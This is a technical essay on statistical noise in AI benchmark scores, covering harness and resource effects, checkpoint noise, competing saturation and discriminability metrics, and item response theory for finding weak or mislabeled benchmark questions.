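In an agentic benchmark, the model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, feeds the results back and trims the conversation when it gets too long. Reported score differences between harnesses are large. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

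Some of these differences are luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. To account for this, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared each change of harness with a rerun of the same harness, using seven models and three harnesses on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. Switching harnesses and rerunning the same one each typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks.

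Four of the models also took 445 other tasks, enough to bound the effect of changing harnesses. In eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in score lay within 5 points of zero. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its replies often hit the maximum length, and OpenCode doesn't let the model continue after that. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but only 1.8 points higher on the other 445.

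Koc and colleagues tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Eleven models ran in all five harnesses. Their combined average ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% depending on the harness, while individual models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found, across many benchmarks, that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects.

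It would be a mistake to conclude that the harness hardly matters for separating models. Weak models widen the range of model effects, just as they inflate the count of separated pairs. Among the top three models, the choice of harness decides who wins:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra's lead over Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 2.4 points |
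| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 4.3 points |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | −0.6 points |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 4.7 points |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | −7.6 points |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 0.6 points |

Astra beats Fable by 4.7 points in Codex and loses by 7.6 in Claude Code. Across the five harnesses, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Each model made 900 attempts in each harness, so luck on individual attempts could produce a standard deviation of at most about 2.3 points. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from how well each model works with each harness.

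The cause can be trivial. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right place, but 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files behind the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw.

### Time and memory limits

Benchmarks also differ in how strictly they limit the computing resources an agent can use. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six resource settings. In the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended allocation, even for a moment. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points.

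Raising resources to three times the recommended allocation cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score did not change significantly because most of the affected tasks would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended allocation, failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

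Generous resource limits can change which model wins. On one statistics task, some models first install standard data-analysis tools and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory.

The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the setups are known to match. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but Anthropic based it mainly on one benchmark and its own models.

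The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach. The team also adopted version numbers that show whether old scores are still comparable. If the first number changes, models must take the test again; if the second changes, regrading the old answers is enough; and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

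### Including the setup in the error bar

An evaluator can estimate setup noise by running a few models under several setups and measuring how much the gaps between them vary. Messing did this with existing results for 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Apart from effects shared by all models, a model's score varied across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error bars, which reflect only repeated runs, separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing added variation between tasks and harnesses, the error bars separated none of them.

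If these harness effects are independent from model to model, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points, close to the 5.1 points for Astra and Fable. Even with unlimited tasks, a gap measured in a single harness would then have to exceed 9.7 points to be expected to hold in others. Testing both models in six harnesses would lower this threshold to 4.0 points.

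This correction widens the error bar, which is appropriate for claims about the models in general. But a company that has already settled on Codex only needs to know which model is better in Codex, so variation between harnesses is irrelevant to it.

Developers can also use setup noise to raise their scores. A developer who tries *K* setups and publishes the best result gains, on average, the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws times the standard deviation between setups. For five setups and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, that is 1.16 × 3.5, or about 4 points, with no improvement in the model. Reporting the average over the setups removes this advantage.

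### Noise between checkpoints

Companies also use benchmarks while they are still developing a model. They may train small models on several candidate datasets, then use the best one to train a large model. This works only if the benchmark ranks the datasets the same way at both sizes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks can do this. They define three quantities:

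signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, over models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation ÷ mean, over the scores of one model's last few checkpoints

signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training. Near the end of training, the model changes little from one checkpoint to the next, so the ups and downs in its score are mostly noise. To check whether this noise reflects the noise between training runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise from starting values (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86). Measuring noise from checkpoints takes much less compute because it requires no extra training.

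The study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models (375 according to its abstract), including 120 late checkpoints from four models. The main test used 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small models ranked in the same order as models with about a billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%. The signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy well (R = 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone did.

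Results for models with 1.5 billion parameters show why it is necessary to measure both signal and noise. MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, has a signal of 0.22, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, has a signal of 0.18. But the noise is 0.25 on MBPP and only 0.005 on HellaSwag.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
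|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| MATH-500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio falls as models approach the top of an easy benchmark and rises when they become good enough to score on a hard one, so it has to be recalculated for each group of models. The signal depends only on the best and worst models in the group, so one unusually weak model can make a benchmark look good even if all the others are tied. Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of spread and chose this one because it best predicted decision accuracy, although the relative standard deviation, which uses every model's score, did almost as well.

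Noise also matters for scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a large model's score from those of smaller models. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. Their prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the model's score varied more across its last 30 checkpoints (R = 0.65). If the model's score varies by 2% between checkpoints, a prediction error below 2% is partly luck.

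### Three ways to raise the ratio

One remedy is to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six parts of AutoBencher, a large set of machine-written questions, raised it by 5 points. Subjects with low ratios may also contain more faulty questions. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be there by chance.

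The result does show that a benchmark with more questions isn't always less noisy. AutoBencher has more than 30,000 questions, yet its scores varied more between checkpoints than those of a 300-question sample from ARC Easy, a school science test.

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints also helps, though only a little. Averaging both the small and the large models' scores raised decision accuracy for the combined score on all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging the small models' scores reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30.

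Changing the metric had the largest effect. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model assigned to the correct answer, in bits per byte of its text, instead of marking answers right or wrong. This can separate two small models that both fail almost every problem in a hard benchmark, because one may assign the correct answers more probability than the other. On MBPP, the new metric raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68% to 95%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. However, the metric requires access to the model's probabilities, and a model that assigns the reference answer a high probability may still fail to produce a correct one.

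### What checkpoint noise leaves out

Wang objects to using variation between checkpoints or training seeds to judge whether a difference is real. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the variation leaves out data noise, just as Terminal-Bench's error bars do. If two models each gave the same answers every time and got 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right, the signal-to-noise ratio would be infinite, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

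Training seeds can also mislead in the other direction. When Wang compared models that differed only in their seed, significant differences turned up more often than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and less often on HellaSwag. Because a seed can affect what a model learns, some of these differences are real differences in ability.

Heineman and colleagues' results don't answer the objection about data noise. Their small and large models took the same questions, so an unrepresentative set would affect both rankings and could still give high decision accuracy. The ratio predicts whether a ranking on these questions will hold for larger models, while Wang asks whether it would hold on other questions. But Heineman and colleagues also point to benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where ordinary standard errors are small but scores still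 jump between checkpoints, a variation that can't be measured from one checkpoint.

Wang accepts the shortcut of leaving out data noise when prediction noise is much larger. If the standard error from data noise is a sixth of that from prediction noise, as it was for Wang's two related training runs on SWE-bench Verified, leaving it out makes the total standard error only about 1% too small. If it is half as large, the upper end of what Wang typically found on MATH-500, the total is 11% too small, and if the two are equal, the total is 29% too small.

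Averaging weakens the case for the shortcut because it reduces only prediction noise. In the SWE-bench example, the two kinds of noise would be equal after 36 independent tries per question. The paired standard error across questions is therefore still needed when averaging over checkpoints. Wang calculated it for the two SWE-bench runs and found that, with one try per question, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

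## Checking separation from published scores alone

Often the only data available are a leaderboard's scores and the number of items. These aren't enough for paired comparisons, which need item-level results, or for measuring setup noise, which requires running the models again. Researchers have therefore proposed several measures of separation that use only published scores. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same benchmark.

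### The saturation index

The index that Akhtar and colleagues applied to 60 benchmarks compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*n*ₑ)

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores in standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low saturation, values up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and higher values very high.

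Unusually, the effective number of items, *n*ₑ, defaults to √*n* rather than *n*, so a test of 500 items counts as 22. On MATH-500, the top five models in the 2025 data range from o3 at 99.2% to Claude Opus 4 at 98.2%. With 22 effective items, the standard error of that gap is 3.4 points, *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, or very high saturation. With all 500 items, the standard error is 0.7 points, *R* is 1.40 and the index is 0.14, or low saturation.

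The same thing happens across the whole study. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √*n* with *n*, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Only 14 stayed when they ignored test size altogether, and 29 stayed when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks than for labeling them, and the number of benchmarks with high or very high saturation, also 29, depends on the choice of √*n*.

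Akhtar and colleagues add that most of the changes were between neighboring categories. That is true of only two of their five worked examples, recalculated here with the full *n*:

| Benchmark | Items | First-to-fifth gap | Index with √*n* | Index with *n* | *R* with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) | 0.6 |
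| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) | 8.7 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size. But larger tests do measure more precisely. Using an effective sample size smaller than *n* is reasonable when items share a source. On DROP, Miller's corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, whereas √*n* would count them as 98. Using the full *n* also overstates precision when the scores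 come from laboratories with different setups, because adding items doesn't reduce the noise from those differences.

For MATH-500, a saturation rating of "very high" is closer to the truth than the full-*n* index's rating of "low". o3 scored 99.2%, which means four wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4 scored 98.2%, which means nine. Suppose each model took the test once and o3 solved every problem that Claude Opus 4 solved, plus five more. In an exact test, that difference falls just short of significance, and any other pattern of disagreement with the same totals falls further short. The scores therefore don't separate o3, ranked first, from Claude Opus 4, ranked fifth.

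The problem is the categories, which Akhtar and colleagues set by looking at index values based on √*n*. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst scores would still differ by 1.6 standard errors on average, by chance alone. That difference gives an index of 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the models are equally good. With the full *n*, it makes more sense to drop the exponential and report *R*, which exceeds 2.7 only 5% of the time for five equal models. By that standard, LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam separate their top five models, but MATH-500 and LiveBench don't.

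With either version of *n*, the index measures how tightly scores cluster, not how close they are to a ceiling, so LiveBench has the highest value in the table even though its top models score only about 79%. A cluster of the same width gets a higher value in the middle of the scale than near the top, because the standard error is larger there. On a 500-item test, a one-point gap gives an index of 0.92 near 99% and more than 0.99 near 50%. A report of the index should therefore include the top score.

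The index also needs the correct number of items. Akhtar and colleagues list GPQA Diamond with 564 items, though it has 198. For the scores they give, the default index is 0.88 with the correct number and 0.80 with the wrong one, both high. With the full *n*, the same mistake would lower the index from 0.16 to 0.005 and make the benchmark look much better at separating models than it is.

### The Discriminability Score

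The saturation index looks only at the top of the leaderboard. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, proposed a measure that uses every model's score. They tested 11 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. Their framework also covers agreement between benchmarks and, with item-level results, questions that weaker models solve and stronger ones fail. For separation, they use

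Discriminability Score = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

where the standard deviation and mean are those of the models' scores. Qian and colleagues consider values above 0.4 good and values below 0.2 minimal. AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, gets 0.74, which they call exceptional. MATH-500 gets 0.16, which they attribute to possible ceiling effects.

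The models' scores are nearly as spread out on MATH-500 as on AIME, with standard deviations of 11.9 and 14.8 points. The share of model pairs more than 2 points apart is also similar, at 87% and 93%. The mean scores differ much more, at 71.5% on MATH-500 and 19.4% on AIME. Because the Discriminability Score divides by the mean, this accounts for a factor of 3.7 in the 4.7-fold difference between the two benchmarks' Discriminability Scores.

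A hard test therefore gets a high value largely for being hard. The arbitrariness is easy to see if we record the percentage of wrong answers instead of right ones. The models, the answers and the gaps are all the same, but MATH-500 now gets 0.39 and AIME gets 0.18. (Heineman and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio also divides by the mean, but it does so in both the signal and the noise, so the effect largely cancels.)

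The fixed 2-point threshold is also a problem because it is loosest on short tests, where small gaps are least reliable. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the threshold removes only exact ties, and a model with five right answers counts as different from a model with four. On MATH-500, 2 points is ten questions.

Qian and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their measure by resampling. The interval for MATH-500 runs from 0.09 to 0.52, and eight of the 15 benchmarks have an interval that starts below 0.2 and ends above 0.4. For those eight, the data can't rule out either minimal or good discrimination. Qian and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to the particular set of models. Lord described this dependence on the group in 1952.

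### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, avoid both the division by the mean and the fixed threshold. They collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026, kept the 158 benchmarks with results for at least three models, and measured discrimination in two ways:

pair ratio = share of pairs whose gap exceeds 2% of the observed range

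percentile spread = (90th percentile of scores − 10th percentile) ÷ 100

The observed range is the highest score minus the lowest. (Zhu and colleagues call the two measures the Effective Differentiation Ratio and the Robust Coefficient of Variation, although the second doesn't divide by the mean as a coefficient of variation normally would.)

The pair ratio can't detect the usual form of saturation, in which all scores move closer together, because its threshold shrinks with the range. Suppose four models score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The range is 30 points, the threshold is 0.6 points, and all six pairs pass. Then four better models score 94%, 95%, 96% and 97%. The range is 3 points and the threshold is 0.06 points, so all six pairs still pass. On a 200-item test, neighboring models in the second group would be two questions apart.

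The pair ratio is also unreliable with few models. HumanEval gets 1.0, but only four models in the collection have a score on it, which makes six pairs. Humanity's Last Exam, with 56 models, gets 0.91. HumanEval's percentile spread of 12.4 points implies a range of at most 18 points, and so a threshold of at most 0.36 points. Each of its 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so any difference between two models that took the test once exceeds the threshold.

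Zhu and colleagues recognize that the ratio is coarse when few models have reported scores; with three models, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They rescale both measures from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average that gives more weight to the measure that varies more across benchmarks. This doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect ratio from four models is still perfect after rescaling. HumanEval's combined discrimination score is 0.55, while MMLU-Pro, with 47 models and a slightly larger percentile spread, scores 0.46.

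The percentile spread falls when scores are squeezed together, and a single unusually weak model hardly affects it. But it leaves out the top tenth of models, which are the ones that matter for comparing frontier models. It can also be large even when the stronger models score about the same. On AIME 2025, the spread is 34 points across 61 models, but their capability-weighted average score is 89%, so much of the spread must come from the weaker models.

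Discrimination makes up only about a third of the full index:

health index = 0.33 × discrimination + 0.36 × headroom + 0.32 × adoption

Zhu and colleagues derived the weights from how much each component varies across benchmarks and how little it overlaps with the other two, then rounded them. Headroom is mostly 100% minus the capability-weighted average score, with a smaller term that extends the recent trend by 30 days. Adoption is the square root of the capability-weighted share of models that report the benchmark. A model's capability is mainly its win rate against other models on every benchmark except the one being judged, so that benchmark's scores don't affect the capability weights used to judge it.

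Humanity's Last Exam ranks first, with 0.68. HumanEval ranks 113th despite its perfect pair ratio, because it has little headroom and few models report it. But the headroom component measures the distance to 100% rather than to the highest achievable score, so errors in the answer key can make a benchmark appear to have more headroom than it does.

Zhu and colleagues checked the index against seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated and five that developers still use at the frontier. The index averaged 0.23 for the saturated group and 0.61 for the frontier group. They describe this as face validity, which is fair because the check is partly circular. They chose the frontier benchmarks because developers still report them, and that raises the adoption component of the index. Changing the threshold for the pair ratio to anything between 0.5% and 5% of the range barely altered the overall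 ranking (correlations of at least 0.96). The ranking therefore depends little on the exact percentage chosen, but any threshold defined as a percentage of the range still fails to detect when scores are squeezed together.

### Pairs with intervals that do not overlap

A threshold based on the standard error solves most of these problems because it depends on the number of items. The paper on Arena-Hard, a 2024 benchmark of difficult chatbot requests, reports such a measure, called separability. It is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Separability resembles Sakai's count of significantly different pairs, but it needs only the intervals, which some leaderboards publish. It also works for scores that aren't percentages, such as ratings from head-to-head votes.

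The measure is strict because two scores with the same standard error must differ by more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors before their intervals stop overlapping. For scores near 95% on GPQA Diamond, that is 6.1 points, compared with 4.3 for an unpaired test and 3.0 for a paired one. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two models are equal. A leaderboard reader who treats every overlap as a tie will miss real differences.

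The share also has two weaknesses. Adding weak models raises it, as it does any count of separated pairs. And it depends on which sources of variation the intervals include. If they reflect only variation between runs, as Terminal-Bench's do, many pairs will look separated that would not be on another set of tasks.

### The gap between the top and the middle

The simplest measure is the best score minus the median score, divided by the range of possible scores. Desai and colleagues used it to screen their 56 benchmarks before comparing model rankings, and called a benchmark saturated if the result was below 0.05. Four benchmarks were saturated: BoolQ, the movie-review test IMDB, and two tests of social bias and values, DecodingTrust Stereotype and CIVICS.

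A fixed threshold is less of a problem here than in the Discriminability Score, because Desai and colleagues used up to 1,000 items per benchmark. With 1,000 items marked right or wrong, the smallest significant gap between two models is at most 4.4 points, so a top model that passes the screen is distinguishable from the median one, though it might not be with 100 items.

The gap doesn't measure how scores are spread between the median and the top. On the easy test from the first section, the median is 85% and the gap is 0.12, well above the threshold, but the test can't distinguish the three frontier models. Desai and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so their median model was far from the frontier. That suited their goal of ranking all 53 models, but the same screen would pass many benchmarks that no longer help anyone choose between the best models.

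The range of possible scores also includes scores that models rarely get. Guessing yields about 50% on a yes-or-no test like BoolQ, so a 5-point gap is a twentieth of the possible range but a tenth of the usable range. The screen is therefore stricter for such tests than for tests with open answers.

### The measures side by side

The table applies all these measures to the 11 models that Qian and colleagues tested. The last column contains invented scores, made by shrinking each model's distance from the top MATH-500 score to a tenth of its real value. The invented scores range from 83.2% to 87.0%, while the real ones range from 49.4% to 87.0%. The confidence intervals are Wilson intervals.

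| Measure | Question it answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MATH-500, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation index with √*n* | How tightly do the top five cluster, with test size mostly discounted? | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| *R* with full *n* | How many standard errors separate first from fifth? | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Discriminability Score | How large is the spread compared with the average score? | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
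| Pair ratio | How evenly are the models spread over whatever range they cover? | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Percentile spread | How far apart are strong and weak models, leaving out the extremes? | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Pairs with separate intervals | How many pairs differ by clearly more than the choice of items would explain? | 24% | 65% | 0% |
| Top-to-median gap | How far is the best model ahead of a typical one? | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

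AIME's Discriminability Score is almost five times that of MATH-500, but MATH-500 gives separate intervals for 36 of the 55 model pairs and AIME for only 13. The share of pairs with separate intervals is the more trustworthy measure for telling these models apart, because AIME has only 30 questions and most of its large gaps could be due to chance. The saturation index has a milder form of the same problem, since it favors AIME when calculated with √*n* and MATH-500 when calculated with the full *n*.

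Every measure except the pair ratio responds to the squeezing. The percentile spread and the top-to-median gap respond correctly but don't account for the number of questions, so the same scores would give the same values on a test of 30 questions as on one of 30,000. They measure how far apart the models' scores are, but someone still has to work out whether the test is long enough to rule out chance as the cause of differences that size.

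If a leaderboard gives the number of items, the most useful single figure is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap, as long as it covers only the models being compared. Among the top five of these 11 models, MATH-500 separates six of the ten pairs and AIME separates one. Among the five frontier models of 2025 that Akhtar and colleagues list, MATH-500 separates no pairs.

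## Finding the questions that still separate models

The measures in the last section use only total scores, so they can show that a benchmark has stopped separating models but not which questions are responsible. Finding those questions requires a table with one row for each model and one column for each question. Each cell is 1 if the model answered the question correctly and 0 if it didn't.

Every benchmark run produces one row of this table, but developers usually publish only the row's average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the whole row and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per benchmark ranges from 11 to 252, which limits what anyone can conclude about a single item, because each column has only one answer per model.

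### Difficulty and item-rest correlation

In the invented table below, six models answer five questions. The second column gives their scores on 100 other questions from the same benchmark.

| | Other questions | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small 3 | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier 1 | 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
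| Frontier 2 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier 3 | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share correct | | 100% | 67% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Correlation, all six models | | none | 0.91 | 0.68 | −0.86 | none |
| Correlation, frontier models only | | none | none | 0.87 | none | none |

The last three rows give the classical item statistics from the first section, difficulty and discrimination. The correlation is the item-rest version, which leaves the item out of the total. Otherwise the item would partly correlate with itself, which would inflate the correlation on a short test.

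Q2 has the highest correlation across all six models, but it can't separate the frontier models because they all solve it. Q3 is the only one of the five that can. The weaker models get Q4 right and the stronger ones get it wrong, which often means that the answer key is wrong. Q1 and Q5 have no correlation because every model got the same result on each.

*EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, counts a correlation of at least 0.30 as good, 0.10 to 0.30 as fair and anything lower as poor. By that standard, 684 of its 871 items are good, 88 are fair and 59 are poor. The correlation can't be calculated for the remaining 40 because every model answered them correctly. True-or-false items have the lowest average correlation, 0.25 compared with 0.51 overall, probably because guessing adds so much noise. But a good correlation doesn't show which models an item separates, as Q2 demonstrates.

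### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by putting models and items on one scale. The common two-parameter version assumes that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination *a* determines how steeply that chance rises around that point. A program estimates every θ, *a* and *b* together by looking for the values that make the observed table most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually give the models in the table an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

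The amount that an item contributes to measuring a model of ability θ is its information:

*I*(θ) = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

This is the square of Lord's *D* for a single item. The expected score on the item rises by *aP*(1 − *P*) per unit of ability, and its standard deviation is √(*P*(1 − *P*)). Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives the formula. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly

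SE(θ) ≈ 1/√(sum of the items' information at θ)

A model at ability 0 has a 50% chance of solving an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, so the item's information at that ability is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. A model at ability 3 has a 98.9% chance, and the information is 0.024, about 23 times less. With 100 such items, the standard error is 0.13 at ability 0 and 0.64 at ability 3. Two models near ability 0 therefore have to differ by about 0.37 units for a significant result, and two near ability 3 by about 1.8. Measuring ability 3 as precisely as ability 0 would take about 2,300 of these items, or 100 items with the same *a* and a difficulty of 3.

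The next table gives the standard error for three tests of 100 items, all with *a* = 1.5. The expected score is in parentheses.

| Model's ability | 100 items with *b* = 0 | 100 items with *b* = 3 | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 (50%) | 0.64 (1%) | 0.18 (26%) |
| 1.5 | 0.23 (90%) | 0.23 (10%) | 0.23 (50%) |
| 3 | 0.64 (99%) | 0.13 (50%) | 0.18 (74%) |

Adding up the items' information at each ability level gives a curve that shows which models a benchmark separates. This curve can differ from what you would expect from the scores. For example, the test with 50 items of each kind is least precise for models that score 50%, because none of its items are close to their level.

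High discrimination alone isn't enough either, because an item with a steep curve separates models very well within a narrow range of ability but hardly at all outside it. An item with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 has four times as much information at ability 0 as the item with *a* = 1.5, but only about 1/22 as much at ability 3.

Fitting the model can be difficult. MMLU-Pro alone has more than 24,000 item parameters, two for each item. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tried a standard statistical package on six benchmarks with results from 2,211 models, and it failed to converge on four of them. One known cause of such failures is columns in which nearly every answer is the same, and saturated benchmarks have many of these. Their algorithm handled all six benchmarks and ran at least 41 times faster than the best alternative.

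### Item difficulty in existing benchmarks

Many items in current benchmarks are too easy to separate strong models. The item-level data paper analyzed the results of 72 models released after June 2024 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and found that a substantial proportion of the items were very easy for them, although MMLU-Pro's developers had designed it to be harder than MMLU. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%.

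MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination than a 567-item sample of MMLU. But the MMLU results came from 66 older models, so the models may explain part of the difference. The difference persisted in most cases when *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compared items of similar difficulty.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an IRT model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using eight strong models and four weak ones. They used a four-parameter version:

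*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The floor *c* is a very weak model's chance of answering correctly, for instance by guessing. The ceiling *d* is an arbitrarily strong model's chance, which may be below 1 if the question is unclear or the answer key is wrong.

Their results show how much discrimination and information can differ. Of the 11 benchmarks, MATH, a set of competition problems, ranks first in average discrimination but tenth in average information. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ranks second in discrimination and last in information. GPQA Diamond ranks last in discrimination and first in information.

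Zhou and colleagues also found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the ability of DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models, was well above 3. They conclude that even the hardest items are too easy for the best models. This conclusion is uncertain because each item's four parameters are estimated from only 12 answers. If every strong model fails an item, it may be very difficult (high *b*) or impossible to answer correctly as marked (low *d*), and we can't tell which from the answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low ceilings of GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA to flawed questions, but some of those questions may have been too hard for models of that generation.

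### Flagging suspect questions

The same ambiguity affects attempts to find errors, but a question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong is more suspicious than one that is merely hard. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested for this pattern using answers from 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. After estimating the models' abilities, they fitted each item twice with the four-parameter curve, once with *d* = 1, which makes stronger models more likely to agree with the key, and once with *d* = 0, which makes them less likely to. If the second curve fits better, the item is suspect.

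The test flagged 874 items. Of the 200 with the strongest evidence, 95% were mislabeled, excluding items where the best answer is a matter of opinion. Across all flagged items, 81% were either mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. If that 3% rate holds for the roughly 18,300 unflagged items in the fit, about 550 of them are mislabeled or subjective, so the test missed more than 40% of all such items.

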